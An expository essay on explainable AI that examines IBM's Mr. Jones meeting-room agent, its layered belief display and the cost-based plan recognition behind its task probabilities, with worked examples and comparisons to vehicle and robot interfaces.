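# Showing What an AI Agent Believes, Where Its Information Came From and Why It Acts

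## An agent that is part of the room

Mr. Jones is an experimental assistant for business meetings, introduced by IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in 2017. It is an AI agent, a system that takes in information, forms beliefs about its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. *Mr. Jones* (Chakraborti, Talamadupula and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the software of a smart room. It uses signals from cameras, microphones and motion sensors to work out what a meeting is about and offer help. The people in the room cannot see this process, so the designers added a display that shows the camera pictures and speech the agent receives, the people and topics it has identified, and the task it believes is under way. A display that separates these levels and links them is a layered display. Research on such displays is part of explainable AI, which tries to make the workings of AI systems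 understandable to people.

### The laboratory before Mr. Jones

*Symbiotic Cognitive Computing* (Farrell, Lenchner and colleagues, 2016) describes the Cognitive Environments Laboratory, a room in Yorktown Heights, New York, built by an IBM group that had been exploring since 2013 how to build computing into physical spaces. The group equipped the room with 25 displays, eight steerable cameras, three depth sensors that track people's positions and hand gestures, and lapel, gooseneck and ceiling microphones. They installed far more equipment than they expected most such rooms to need so that they could find out which of it worked.

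An earlier agent, Celia, already ran on this equipment. It answered spoken commands, and its trouble with speech led the team to build a first, modest version of a layered display. The team wanted Celia to carry out more than 90 percent of experienced users' commands. The speech recogniser's accuracy per word was in the low to mid 90 percent range, and commands ran from 5 to 20 words or more. If errors are independent, a recogniser with 95 percent accuracy per word gets every word of a ten-word command right only about 60 percent of the time. A wrong word does not always spoil a command, but the team missed its target. They retrained the recogniser, gave it a list of 8,500 company names, and added a running transcript and Celia's interpretation of the command to the screen. When a request went wrong, the user could now check whether Celia had misheard it, and repeat it. Farrell and colleagues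 also added an undo function for misheard commands that had already run.

### Engage and Orchestrate

Celia acted only when a user called it by name and asked for something specific. Mr. Jones was an attempt to drop that requirement. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, two analysts, Mishal and Jeff, walk in, stop in front of the screen and start talking about companies that their firm might acquire, perhaps ones similar to Kawasaki Motors. Neither of them addresses the room. Mr. Jones has four observations: the cameras show two people, face recognition matches them to Mishal and Jeff, image processing places them in front of the screen, and a language classifier links their transcribed words to mergers and acquisitions. The agent uses these observations to calculate the probabilities of the plans people might be following. Its confidence that the two are working on mergers and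 acquisitions rises, and it steps in once that confidence passes a threshold.

The watching half of this is a loop called *Engage*. The agent gathers speech transcripts, images and positions, then uses them to infer which task or goal people are pursuing, a step known as plan recognition. It then acts in a limited way, by reserving services that the likely task will need, displaying the reasoning and summarising the meeting.

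*Orchestrate* is the half in which the agent joins the work. The agent can execute a step itself, critique a decision the group is considering, suggest a new one, or explain why it made a suggestion. In the acquisitions meeting, it might fill in a table of candidate companies, or propose deleting a column because every company has the same entry in it. The people make the final decision throughout.

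A module with the confusingly similar name of Orchestrator connects the sensing services for sound, video and motion to Celia's functions and the reasoning components of Mr. Jones. Most of these run asynchronously, each delivering results when it has them without waiting for the rest. The Orchestrator passes the information along, keeps a record of the system's current state, and coordinates what happens next. That may be a physical change, such as new content on a wall screen, or only a change in what the system holds to be true.

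The agent needs some knowledge before any sensor reports. Developers or users write a configuration file that lists the known people, the locations in the room, the devices and whether each is on, and the tasks the room supports, with the people and equipment each task involves. System logs are meant to supply the rest over time. The *Engage* process needs only coarse facts, such as who is present and what they seem to be talking about, while *Orchestrate* needs detailed knowledge of, for example, how a discussion of acquisitions runs.

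In 2017, the working system and its display covered *Engage*. Chakraborti and colleagues list the planning and execution problems of *Orchestrate* as work they would like to do next, so the agent that critiques and suggests was still mostly a design.

### Terms

An *embedded agent* is an agent whose sensors and actuators are spread through an environment, so that it has no single visible body. Mr. Jones perceives through cameras on several sides of the room and acts through whichever screen or speaker suits the moment. The literature does not use one term consistently for such agents. *A Cognitive Assistant for Visualizing and Analyzing Exoplanets* (Kephart, Dibia and colleagues, 2018) describes a related agent, built by several of the same people, as an "embodied cognitive agent", meaning software that shares a physical space with people. Both labels fit this kind of system, but "embedded"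 has the advantage of not suggesting a robot.

A *belief* is whatever the agent's internal state represents as true or likely, often with a probability attached. In one published snapshot of Mr. Jones's display, the agent's strongest belief is that a tour of the laboratory is in progress. Calling it a belief does not imply that the agent is conscious. For example, a tutorial for the programming library *JS-son* (2020) has three toy agents in a room: a porter that locks and unlocks the door on request, one agent that prefers the door locked and one that prefers it unlocked. The porter's beliefs are stored values that the programmer supplies, along with its plans, when creating it.

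*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) gives the standard formal definition of a *plan* as a sequence of actions π = ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₙ⟩ that turns the current state I into a goal state G. The plan's cost c(π) is the sum of the costs of its steps. A plan for helping Mishal and Jeff might be to open the acquisitions application, retrieve companies similar to Kawasaki Motors and place them in a table. In Mr. Jones, the agent also attributes plans to the people it is watching, so "plan" can refer to theirs, as in the belief "Mishal and Jeff are comparing companies", or to the agent's own, which includes steps such as "Open the table".

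A *trace* is the recorded sequence of what an agent observed, reasoned and did. For this meeting, it would start with two people at the door, continue through the face matches and the classified phrases, and end when the confidence crossed the threshold and the offer of help appeared. Mr. Jones's automatic minutes are similar but less detailed. The system compiles them by sampling its display of beliefs at intervals, so that someone who missed the meeting can catch up.

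A *mental model* is a person's idea of how the agent works and what it will do. Somebody who learned the room with Celia may well think that it responds only to its name. That model is wrong under Mr. Jones, which also treats ordinary conversation as input. The person may be startled when a screen changes, or may say things they would rather the system had not used. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues trace the need for explanation to such gaps between the user's model and the system's, and to people's limited ability to follow long computations. They name smart rooms with distributed sensors as one place where the gaps arise.

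### What people ask, and who is asking

The questions a display has to answer predate Mr. Jones. In 2001 Bellotti and Edwards argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* that systems which act on what they sense must be able to show their users "what they know, how they know it", and what action they are taking as a result. Their plainest example is a thermostat. It can measure the temperature but cannot determine that the room is too hot, because that depends on who is in it and whether she has just come back from a run. She therefore has to be able to take over, which requires seeing what the thermostat is set to do. If the room is sweltering and the setting is sensible, she can conclude that the cooling is broken. If the thermostat were hidden, the system might work exactly as well, but she would have no way to reach that conclusion.

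Bellotti and Edwards's wording, which covers only the current action in its last part, can be changed slightly to ask for the reason as well. This gives three questions about an agent like Mr. Jones: what does it know, how does it know it, and why did it do that? It might know that Jeff is in the room and the topic is acquisitions, perhaps from a camera match and certain phrases in the transcript. It showed the table because its confidence in the task had passed the threshold and the table was the next step in a plan.

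The questions need separate answers because an agent can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose Jeff had only read a headline about a merger aloud, but the two of them happened to be meeting about acquisitions. The agent's belief would be true but its grounds would be poor, and displaying the belief alone would not reveal the problem. The belief and its grounds could also both be sound, but the agent could still interrupt at a bad time.

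Bellotti and Edwards also saw an engineering obstacle that applies directly to a room run through an Orchestrator. They were responding to a proposal to build such systems from reusable components that separate sensing and inference from the applications that act. An application built this way receives a conclusion without the grounds for it, so it cannot explain that conclusion. If a smart room's recognition module receives only "Jeff is present", answering "how does it know?" requires retrieving the camera frame from another module.

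Developers want these answers so they can find the component that failed. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues divides developers into those who write the planning algorithm, who may need to look at the search itself, and those who write the model of the domain, which in Mr. Jones's case means the configuration file. Users want an explanation in terms of the task: what the agent took the goal to be and why this step serves it. They mostly don't care about the algorithm or the domain model.

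Others never chose to use the agent. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard on transparency for autonomous systems that treats bystanders as a separate group. A system should identify itself at the start of an interaction, and at higher levels of the standard it should also warn people about the data it collects. A visitor to a room full of cameras has good reason to want both. The standard's remaining groups are safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, who can all be called *auditors*. Auditors usually arrive afterwards, so a live display is of little use to them unless someone has recorded it. The paper therefore calls for the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would ideally include the internal decision process leading up to the accident.

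For users, the standard starts with the question "why did you do that?" and adds a harder one about what the agent would do if something else happened. In its example, the user of a care robot asks what the robot would do if she fell down. Answers to such questions help users build a mental model that covers situations they have not yet met, which a display of what is happening now can do only indirectly.

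### Three claimed benefits and no user study

In *Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent*, published a year after the first paper, Chakraborti, Fadnis and colleagues sorted Mr. Jones's display into levels and described its uses. Showing the raw inputs should help with debugging, since a person can check whether the agent received enough information to decide correctly. They thought this especially useful for an agent spread through a room, where it is hard to tell which events the agent caused. Showing the people and topics extracted from those inputs should improve situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. Showing the agent's decision process should help establish trust.

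All of these benefits are plausible and can be tested. If the display helps with debugging, people who have it should find planted faults more often or faster than people who do not. If it improves situation awareness, they should answer questions about the meeting more accurately, though they might do worse if watching the display makes them miss the conversation. Trust is harder to evaluate, because a display that made people trust the agent more whether or not it was right would score well on a questionnaire but do harm in use. The sensible target is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the agent can do.

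Neither paper tests any of the three on users. The 2017 paper offers a recorded video of people interacting in the laboratory while the display updates, and a sample of the automatic minutes. It reports that user studies were in progress. The 2018 paper is a conference demonstration. The two people whom the agent recognises in the 2017 snapshot are "Kartik" and "Mishal", the first names of two of the system's designers, who would have known how it worked without the display. Chakraborti, Fadnis and colleagues (2019) later reported a successful deployment in the laboratory and further deployments that became "success stories". This is evidence that the system ran and was adopted, but not that the display helped anyone find a fault. Similarly, more than 50 groups of executives had seen Celia by 2016, but Farrell and colleagues note that there had been no formal evaluation.

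This was normal for the field. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and could confirm that 128 of them, or 0.7 percent, had tested their explanations on people. The figure is probably too low, because they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human testing and would have missed studies reported only in the body of a paper. But they point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 percent. There is better evidence for related methods than for Mr. Jones's display. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants watched a simulated robot cross a building, asked for explanations where their floor map differed from the robot's, and in most cases judged correctly whether its route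 was valid and optimal. That supports explaining a plan to someone with an outdated map, but it doesn't show how a wall of camera feeds and probabilities affects people in the middle of a meeting.

### Agents that read instead of watch

Many newer agents are built around a language model and work on web pages, files and the output of other programs. They raise the same questions for much the same reasons. A person who asks such an agent to compare suppliers sees a recommendation, but typically has not read the twelve pages and two spreadsheets behind it. What the agent knows depends on which of these it opened. Its information about a price may come from one outdated page, and its reason for emailing a supplier may be clear only from the steps that led to the email. Its actions are also spread across files, accounts and browser windows where people and other programs make changes.

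Some of these agents also work in rooms. The agent in *PAIR* (2026), a project that brings household robots into the smart home, learns about the house by calling software tools that list the rooms and devices and report their states. Its instructions require it to base answers on what the tools return, even when the user claims otherwise, and never to report success without confirmation. It also works from a log that records each action it chose, when it chose it, and whether the execution has returned.

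## The three layers of the display

Chakraborti and colleagues call the screen the "mind of Mr. Jones". It has five widgets, a large one across the top and four smaller ones below, which all update as people in the room move and talk.

The large widget lists the nine tasks the room supported at the time, each with the agent's probability that it is the one under way. Each task has a provenance button that opens the grounds for its probability, shown as a plan that would achieve the task and fits what the agent has observed.

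The smaller widget at the top left is a word cloud of the same tasks, with more probable tasks in larger letters. The one to its right lists the people the agent currently recognises. The bottom-left widget shows snapshots from four cameras, which the system samples 10 to 20 times a second. The bottom-right widget is a word cloud of what people have said recently.

In the recorded demonstration, two people talk about the laboratory. One of them explains the display while it is on the wall, and the other describes how a mergers and acquisitions task works. The microphones also pick up the explanation of the display, so talking about the display can change what it shows.

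### What belongs in each layer

The *raw inputs* layer shows the data as the agent receives them, before it has identified anything in them. It includes the camera snapshots and the cloud of recent speech.

*Scene understanding* is what the agent extracts from those data about who is present, where they are and what they are talking about. Chakraborti and colleagues call this layer lower-level reasoning. It includes the list of recognised people.

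*Higher-level reasoning* combines the extracted facts with knowledge that is not in the scene, and shows what the agent concludes. Both task widgets belong to this layer. A person with one camera frame and some photographs of staff could check that Jeff is standing at the screen. To check that he is on a tour, she would also need to know what happens on tours. Mr. Jones gets that knowledge from its task models.

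The screen covers the middle layer, scene understanding, least well. This layer is supposed to include topics and positions, but the descriptions of the five widgets mention only people. Positions and the intents behind what people say are among the grounds for the task beliefs, so a user who wants to know how the agent classified a conversation may have to click a provenance button to look for the answer.

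### A merger discussion mistaken for a tour

Suppose Mishal and Jeff are at the screen comparing companies to buy, and Mr. Jones assigns a 70 percent probability to a tour and 10 percent to mergers and acquisitions. Both task widgets show the error but not its cause. The table below shows how each of three possible faults would appear on the rest of the screen: the microphone is dead; face recognition has mistaken Jeff for Ana, who leads the laboratory's tours; or the configuration file says that an acquisitions meeting needs a lawyer.

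| Part of the screen | Dead microphone | Jeff mistaken for Ana | Wrong task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera snapshots | Two people talking at the screen | Two people talking at the screen | Two people talking at the screen |
| Recent speech | Empty, or words from before the fault | "Kawasaki", "acquire", "revenue" | "Kawasaki", "acquire", "revenue" |
| People recognised | Mishal, Jeff | Mishal, Ana | Mishal, Jeff |
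| Task probabilities | Tour highest | Tour highest | Tour highest |
| Provenance | A tour plan that rests on where people stand, with no speech in it | A tour plan with Ana as the guide | An acquisitions plan that cannot start without a lawyer |

The dead microphone is the easiest to find, since the user can see two people talking while no new words appear. The mistaken identity is obvious, but only to someone who knows Jeff. The wrong task model leaves nothing odd in the lower widgets, so the user has to rule out the other faults and then open the provenance of the task that should have come first, which is not the natural button to press when the screen shows "tour".

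The process of elimination isn't conclusive here either. The language classifier might have received every word correctly and still classified the conversation's topic as laboratory demonstrations. Because the display has no widget for topics, that fault would look much like a wrong task model until someone read the provenance closely.

### Hard cases at the boundaries

Chakraborti and colleagues count the speech recogniser's output as a raw input, although a model produced it. This is reasonable for the planning software, which never receives the sound, but less reasonable for a person looking for a fault, because the fault may be in the recogniser. Celia's misheard commands were faults of this kind, and newer recognisers can also produce text when nobody has spoken.

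*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) ran Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on 301,317 recordings without speech, so any text it produced was invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that in that test one version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3 percent of inputs, often repeated acknowledgements or phrases typical of subtitles. Most of the recordings contained sounds rather than silence, so this figure does not measure the rate for a dead microphone. Silence can also cause other models to invent speech. For two silent clips in *MECAT* (2025), a benchmark for audio understanding, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B reported someone saying "I'm going to go ahead and do that", while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either.

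With such a recogniser, the dead microphone might fill the speech cloud with bland phrases instead of leaving it empty, so the first column of the table would need changing. It seems best to treat "raw" as relative to a component. The transcript is raw for the planner but an interpretation for anyone checking the audio. A simple volume meter beside the transcript would give that person something to check it against.

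The word clouds have a different problem, which is that they are easy to misread. The agent's belief about the task is the set of probabilities, and the task cloud is a second, less exact picture of it. Viewers can't read 40 percent from the size of a word, and "mergers and acquisitions" takes up more room than "tour" even when the two are equally likely. The speech cloud summarises an input rather than a belief, but it looks like the task cloud, so someone who sees a large "Kawasaki" beside a large "tour" could easily suppose that the agent is confident of something about Kawasaki.

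The speech cloud also contains less than the agent used. IBM's Watson Conversation service receives the full transcript and turns it into observations for plan recognition, but the screen shows only the cloud. The cloud omits word order, who spoke and probably "not", since word clouds usually drop short common words. A decision to buy Kawasaki and a decision not to could therefore look identical. The cloud can help someone notice that the microphone has failed, but it can't show which sentence moved the agent towards a tour.

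Finally, information sometimes flows downwards. When Mr. Jones builds a plan to explain what it has observed, it can fill in likely assignments for people it has not identified. Chakraborti and colleagues reasonably mention this as a sign that the system copes well with uncertainty. But the agent might label a stranger "tour guide" because a tour is already the most likely task. If that label appeared in the list of recognised people, a user would take it for independent evidence of a tour. The display should show the guess with the plan that produced it, or mark it as different from a face match.

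### Detection, prediction and manoeuvre planning

Designers of automated vehicles divide the process at different points. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) starts from a standard hierarchy in which cameras, radar, laser scanners, maps and satellite positioning feed a model of the surroundings. Situation detection finds the objects, situation prediction estimates what they will do, and manoeuvre planning chooses the vehicle's path.

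Colley and colleagues tested how each level affects passengers' trust by drawing all three over a video of a drive through the German city of Ulm, as if on the windshield. For detection, they coloured pedestrians and cyclists red, other vehicles blue and signposts yellow. For prediction, a circle above each person was dark blue if the person intended to cross, light blue if they intended to stay on the pavement and yellow if the system could not determine which. Arrows showed where other vehicles would go, shading from blue to pink as the prediction became less certain. For the third level, similar arrows showed the vehicle's own path. Neural networks supplied the colouring and the pedestrians' intentions, but the researchers added the arrows by hand in video-editing software, so the arrows are a mock-up of a planner's output.

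Detection corresponds closely to scene understanding. Predicting that a pedestrian intends to cross is similar to recognising that Mishal and Jeff intend to compare companies. Both involve inferring a goal from behaviour, though the vehicle predicts only seconds ahead. Manoeuvre planning has no counterpart among Mr. Jones's five widgets, which show what the agent thinks people are doing but not what it will do next.

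The vehicle display has no separate layer of raw inputs because the passenger can look at the road, which makes some errors much easier to notice. If the system misses a pedestrian, the passenger can see that she isn't marked in red. When Mr. Jones misses a person, the user has to compare the list of names with the snapshots to notice that one is missing. Colley and colleagues wanted to mark every relevant object because passengers might assume that the vehicle had failed to detect anything left unmarked.

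The advantage disappears when the passenger cannot see the object. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) kept the same three levels and turned the display into 16 adjustable settings, such as the transparency of the colouring and the size of the arrows. One setting adds cars hidden behind buildings, using information the vehicle receives through connections to other traffic. The passenger cannot check those markings against the road and would need some view of the source, as Mr. Jones's users do.

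### Scene graphs as a middle layer

Robots in 2026 often represent a scene as a *scene graph*, a structured list of objects and the relations between them. *PORTER* (2026) describes such graphs as more compact than the dense sensor data they summarise. They are also easy to turn into text that a language model can read.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) presents Thea, software that lets a vision-language model control a robot by calling tools for moving, grasping and looking. In Thea's graph, a cup's entry might include the name cup_2, a rough position and size, a confidence value, the time the robot last saw the cup and a link to a picture. Relations record that one thing is on, inside, near or holding another. A cabinet's entry includes its contents, and the robot's own entry includes whatever is in its gripper.

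Before each decision, the model gets a brief of the graph rather than the whole graph. The brief lists every object with its position, confidence and freshness but omits sizes, most relations and pictures. If a user asks for the red cup and the brief contains three cups, the model can request the stored pictures and compare colours. The brief compresses a layer better than a word cloud does, because it keeps an entry for every object and the model can retrieve the missing detail with one query.

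Thea puts the brief next to current camera images and measured distances to obstacles, and keeps the goal and phase of the task in separate notes. All three of Mr. Jones's layers are therefore present, although a model reads them rather than a person at a screen. The graph can also retain objects that are out of view, such as a cup in a closed cabinet, while the list of people covers only who is in the room now.

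That memory depends partly on the robot's actions. After each manipulation, a separate model uses camera images to classify it as a success or a failure, and only a success can change the graph. Wang and colleagues tested this model on 90 moments from robot runs. It was right 93.3 percent of the time, and every error was a failure classified as a success. Such an error could make the graph show a cup in the gripper when the cup is still on the table. A display of the graph alone would repeat the error, so a viewer would need the live camera image to catch it.

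Some scene graphs also contain things that no sensor has detected. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes belief scene graphs, which extend to regions the robot has not observed so that it can decide where to explore. In the vehicle hierarchy, these entries would be closer to prediction than to detection. Drawing a guessed cup the same way as a detected one would hide that difference.

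Agents that work on text and web pages can have a middle layer too, though what counts as the scene depends on which facts the task needs. On a simulated shopping site, *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) gives its agent a light graph of the interface instead of the page's full structure. For a text-based crafting game, it uses only a short summary of the current state, without a graph of objects.

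Graphs vary widely in how much of a scene they capture. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory*, Pandey, Garg and colleagues (2026) had an agent walk through two to seven rooms of simulated houses while a vision-language model wrote a graph for each frame. The graphs included only 24.1 percent of the object types in view. The room label changed 13.6 times per walk, while the actual room changed 2.1 times, so a person watching the label live would have seen the agent appear to jump between kitchen and bedroom.

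Pandey and colleagues then tried four repairs: sharper images, a fixed list of object names, rules for renaming or deleting unreliable types, and room boundaries at doorways. They measured the share of questions about the walk that a fixed set of rules could answer from the graph alone, which rose from 27.2 to 37.4 percent. Not every repair helped. The renaming and deleting rules raised the standard score for object recognition from 48.8 to 56.3, but the share of answerable questions fell from 36.2 to 35.2 percent. A drop that small could be chance. On questions about which of two objects came into view first, however, the share fell from 46.6 to 32.9 percent, because the rules had deleted objects those questions were about. Anyone tidying a display faces the same trade-off between removing false entries and losing useful ones, and a viewer will notice a false entry more readily than a missing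 one.

The doorway repair made the count of rooms far more accurate, but it also made questions about what was in a given room harder to answer. The graph listed objects under the room the agent was standing in, even when the agent had seen them through a door. The same ambiguity could arise in a smart room with a glass wall, where an object seen from the meeting room might be outside it.

Identity is another gap. *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes how the repaired graphs store types rather than individuals, so two chairs in a room become one entry with a count of two. This is enough for some questions about furniture. A meeting-room display built the same way could show that two people were present, but not that Jeff had left and Ana had come in.

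### Other ways to draw the layers

Mr. Jones uses lists, pictures and word clouds on a flat screen. Robotics researchers have tried many other forms of display. Walker, Phung and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction*, surveyed 175 papers published over 30 years and sorted the graphics in them into four categories: virtual objects, changes to a robot's appearance, robot status and robot comprehension. The last two cover the kind of information on Mr. Jones's screen.

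*Robot status* describes the machine itself, including readings such as battery level and temperature, the robot's pose and location, and whether each sensor and actuator is working, with the reason if it is not. Mr. Jones's screen lacks this last item. In the dead-microphone case, a notice that microphone 2 has disconnected would identify the fault without anyone having to interpret an empty word cloud.

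*Robot comprehension* covers what the robot believes. Walker and colleagues divide it into environment, entities and task. For the environment, designers have displayed camera images, three-dimensional reconstructions, numerical readings, the areas that sensors cover, and regions the robot has inferred, such as where it can safely drive. For entities, they have used labels, outlines, notes that an object is heavy or fragile, and pictures of things hidden behind a wall. For the task, they have used arrows, paths, progress bars, previews of where an object will end up, and markers pointing to where the robot heard a sound.

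This division groups items that Mr. Jones's layers separate. A camera image and a map of safe regions both belong to the environment, although the image is a raw input and the map is a product of analysis. Sorting by subject helps a designer find ways to depict a room or a person. But someone tracing an error needs to know how much processing produced each graphic, and cannot tell that from the subject alone.

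Augmented reality can also combine layers in one drawing. In an example from the survey, a line on the floor shows the robot's intended path curving around a wall. The viewer learns that the robot has detected the wall and plans to avoid it. If the line ran through the wall, she would also need the sensor data to tell whether the robot had failed to detect the wall or had planned badly.

Linked views are one way to provide them. *A User Interface for Sense-making of the Reasoning Process* (Wang, Deigmoeller and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface for robot developers that lets users switch between the robot's camera view, its knowledge graph and a three-dimensional map showing the graph's objects at their actual positions. Mr. Jones has no body with a pose or path to draw, but the same approach could put the name "Ana" over Jeff's face in the camera picture, where the mismatch would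 be hard to miss.

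## How the agent works out what people are doing

The percentages at the top of Mr. Jones's screen come from plan recognition. Chakraborti and colleagues use an algorithm that Ramírez and Geffner introduced in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010). It treats recognition as planning in reverse, inferring the goal from some of the actions instead of finding actions that achieve a given goal. Researchers usually call the problem goal recognition when only the goal matters.

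Most earlier methods compared behaviour with a library of known plans. Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with a description of what each possible action requires, changes and costs. An ordinary planner can then construct plans as needed, including plans nobody wrote down in advance. In Mr. Jones, the candidate goals are the nine tasks the room supports.

### Two plans for every task

For each candidate goal G, the recogniser uses the planner to find two plans that achieve G. The first is the lowest-cost plan that *fits* the observations O, meaning that it contains all the observed actions in the order they happened, with any number of other actions in between. The second is the lowest-cost plan that *avoids* O, meaning that it does not contain the whole observed sequence, though it may contain some of the actions. Let D be the cost of the avoiding plan minus the cost of the fitting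 plan.

A large positive D means that people pursuing G would have had to go out of their way to behave differently, so G predicts the observations well. A negative D means that what they did was a detour. The formula for the likelihood, which is the probability of the observations if the goal is G, turns this difference into a number between 0 and 1:

P(O|G) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·D))

Ramírez and Geffner write the difference the other way round, as fitting cost minus avoiding cost, but the result is the same. They assume the probability of behaviour falls exponentially with its cost. The probability of O given G is then proportional to exp(−b × fitting cost), and the probability of not-O given G to exp(−b × avoiding cost). These two probabilities must add to 1, which gives the formula. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza, 2019) gives an equivalent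 form.

Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior P(G), which is how probable the task was before anyone did anything:

P(G|O) ∝ P(O|G) · P(G)

The agent divides each product by the sum of the products for all the candidate goals, so the results add up to 1. A display can show them as percentages.

The positive constant b sets how rational the agent assumes people are. If b is close to zero, every likelihood is close to 0.5 and the observations hardly matter. If b is large, one wasted step can nearly rule out a task.

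Comparing the fitting plan with the avoiding plan keeps information that would be lost by comparing it with the best plan of any kind. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of someone on a grid who can move only up, down and sideways, and whose first move is up. One possible destination is straight ahead, and two others are ahead but off to the left and right. Going up is on a shortest route to all three, so it doesn't make the trip to any of them longer. But only the destination straight ahead takes more moves to reach if the person doesn't go up first. Someone heading there is therefore more likely to start by going up than someone heading for either of the others, so the comparison with the avoiding plan gives that destination the highest probability.

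### A tour that becomes a merger meeting

Suppose Mr. Jones is considering only two candidate tasks, a tour and a merger meeting, with equal priors, b = 1 and a cost of 1 for every action. Mishal and Jeff come in and stop at a wall of demonstrations. The stop is on the way for a tour but a detour for a merger meeting. Then one of them asks for companies similar to Kawasaki Motors. The table gives invented plan costs and the results.

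| Observations so far | Task | Fitting plan | Avoiding plan | D | Likelihood | Probability shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the wall | Tour | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Stop at the wall | Merger meeting | 7 | 5 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Stop, then request | Tour | 10 | 6 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Stop, then request | Merger meeting | 7 | 5 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

The tour falls from 89 to 13 percent because of one sentence. A tour that includes a request for companies needs four extra steps. The ordinary six-step tour includes the stop but not the request, so it now counts as avoiding the sequence. Nothing changes for the merger meeting, because its seven-step plan already contained such a request.

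The recogniser computes these costs over the whole sequence each time, so the −4 is the score for the stop and the request together, and it replaces the earlier 3. Using 0.89 as the new prior for the tour and then applying the new likelihoods would count the stop twice and give the tour 55 percent instead of 13.

The percentage shown for the merger meeting rose from 11 to 87, although the meeting's likelihood stayed at 0.12. When plan costs are exact, a new observation can never raise any task's likelihood. Every plan that contains the longer sequence of observations also contains the shorter one, so the cost of fitting the observations can't fall and the cost of avoiding them can't rise. A task's percentage therefore rises only when the other tasks' likelihoods fall proportionally more than its own.

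The result depends heavily on b. With the same evidence and plans, the tour's probability after the stop at the wall would be 56 percent if b were 0.1 and more than 99 percent if b were 3.

### Turning observations into a planning problem

An ordinary planner doesn't take observations as input, so the recogniser has to write them into the problem. It adds a new fact for each one, which works like a box on a checklist. Stopping at the wall now also ticks the first box. Asking for similar companies ticks the second, but only if the first is already ticked. The planner then solves two problems for the tour, one where it must end with the last box ticked and one where it must end with that box empty. Ramírez and Geffner prove that the solutions to the first problem are exactly the plans that fit the observations, and the solutions to the second are exactly the plans that don't. If people do the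 same thing twice, the second occurrence becomes a separate action with a different name.

Chakraborti and colleagues describe this step as turning the observations into actions in a new planning problem, whose solution must carry them out in the observed order. This is closer to Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method, which added new actions, than to their 2010 version, which enforces the order in the same way but only adds effects to existing actions. Both methods require the observations to be actions, so a phrase in the transcript must first be converted into an action such as "discuss acquisitions".

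To find the cost of the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations, the planner has to find a plan. For the merger meeting, that plan might be to enter, stop at the wall, ask for similar companies, compare them and choose one. The sensors reported the first three steps, and the planner filled in the rest. The recogniser therefore gets an explanatory plan, the one behind the provenance button, without extra computation.

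Calculating the probabilities takes a lot of computation. With nine tasks, every update requires solving 18 planning problems. Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on simulated behaviour in six domains, one of which was stacking lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. Given only a tenth of the actions, an optimal planner always put the true word among the most likely ones, but took about 20 minutes per problem. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but never put the true word among the most likely ones. In a kitchen domain with three possible meals, the same fast planner took less than two seconds and was right about as often as the optimal one. The method is probably fast enough for a room with a few simple tasks, but poor plans make the probabilities less accurate, even though the percentages on the screen look just as precise.

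The method also depends on four assumptions:

1. People act roughly efficiently.
2. The true task is on the list.
3. The model of actions is right.
4. The observations are correct.

### People act roughly efficiently

The 2009 method required the observed agent to act with perfect efficiency. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent crosses a grid towards one of six destinations, on a path that isn't the shortest route to any of them. The 2009 method would have ruled out all six, but the 2010 method ranks them, and by the eleventh step the true destination is clearly ahead.

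This tolerance has limits. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) showed that leading cost-based recognisers gave counter-intuitive results even when the observed agent was only slightly inefficient. Habits are especially difficult to handle because they are not random. If Mishal and Jeff always look at the demonstration wall before they start work, the screen will show a tour at 89 percent at the beginning of every merger meeting. Lowering b would bring the probabilities closer together, but the tour would still rank first.

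The formula is also approximate because it considers only an optimal plan of each kind. Suppose a task has four optimal plans and only one fits the observations. D is then zero and the likelihood is 0.5, as Ramírez and Geffner point out, although 0.25 would be more reasonable. When people can do a task in many ways, the formula may therefore overestimate the likelihood of any one of them.

### The true task is on the list

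*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) notes that the standard definition of goal recognition assumes there is a goal that explains the observations. This assumption is the most serious one for a display, because when it fails, the screen can show a confident wrong answer.

Suppose Mishal and Jeff are interviewing a job candidate, which is not a task the room supports. They show her the demonstration wall, then ask about the companies she has worked for. Say that D is −4 for a merger meeting and −8 for a tour, the two listed tasks. The likelihoods are 0.018 and 0.0003, so both tasks are very poor explanations. But Bayes' rule divides each likelihood by their sum, so the screen shows a merger meeting at 98 percent. If the conversation fit both tasks even less well and D fell to −6 and −10, the screen would still show 98 percent. Since Mr. Jones acts once its confidence passes a threshold,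 it might well put a table of acquisition targets on the wall in front of the candidate.

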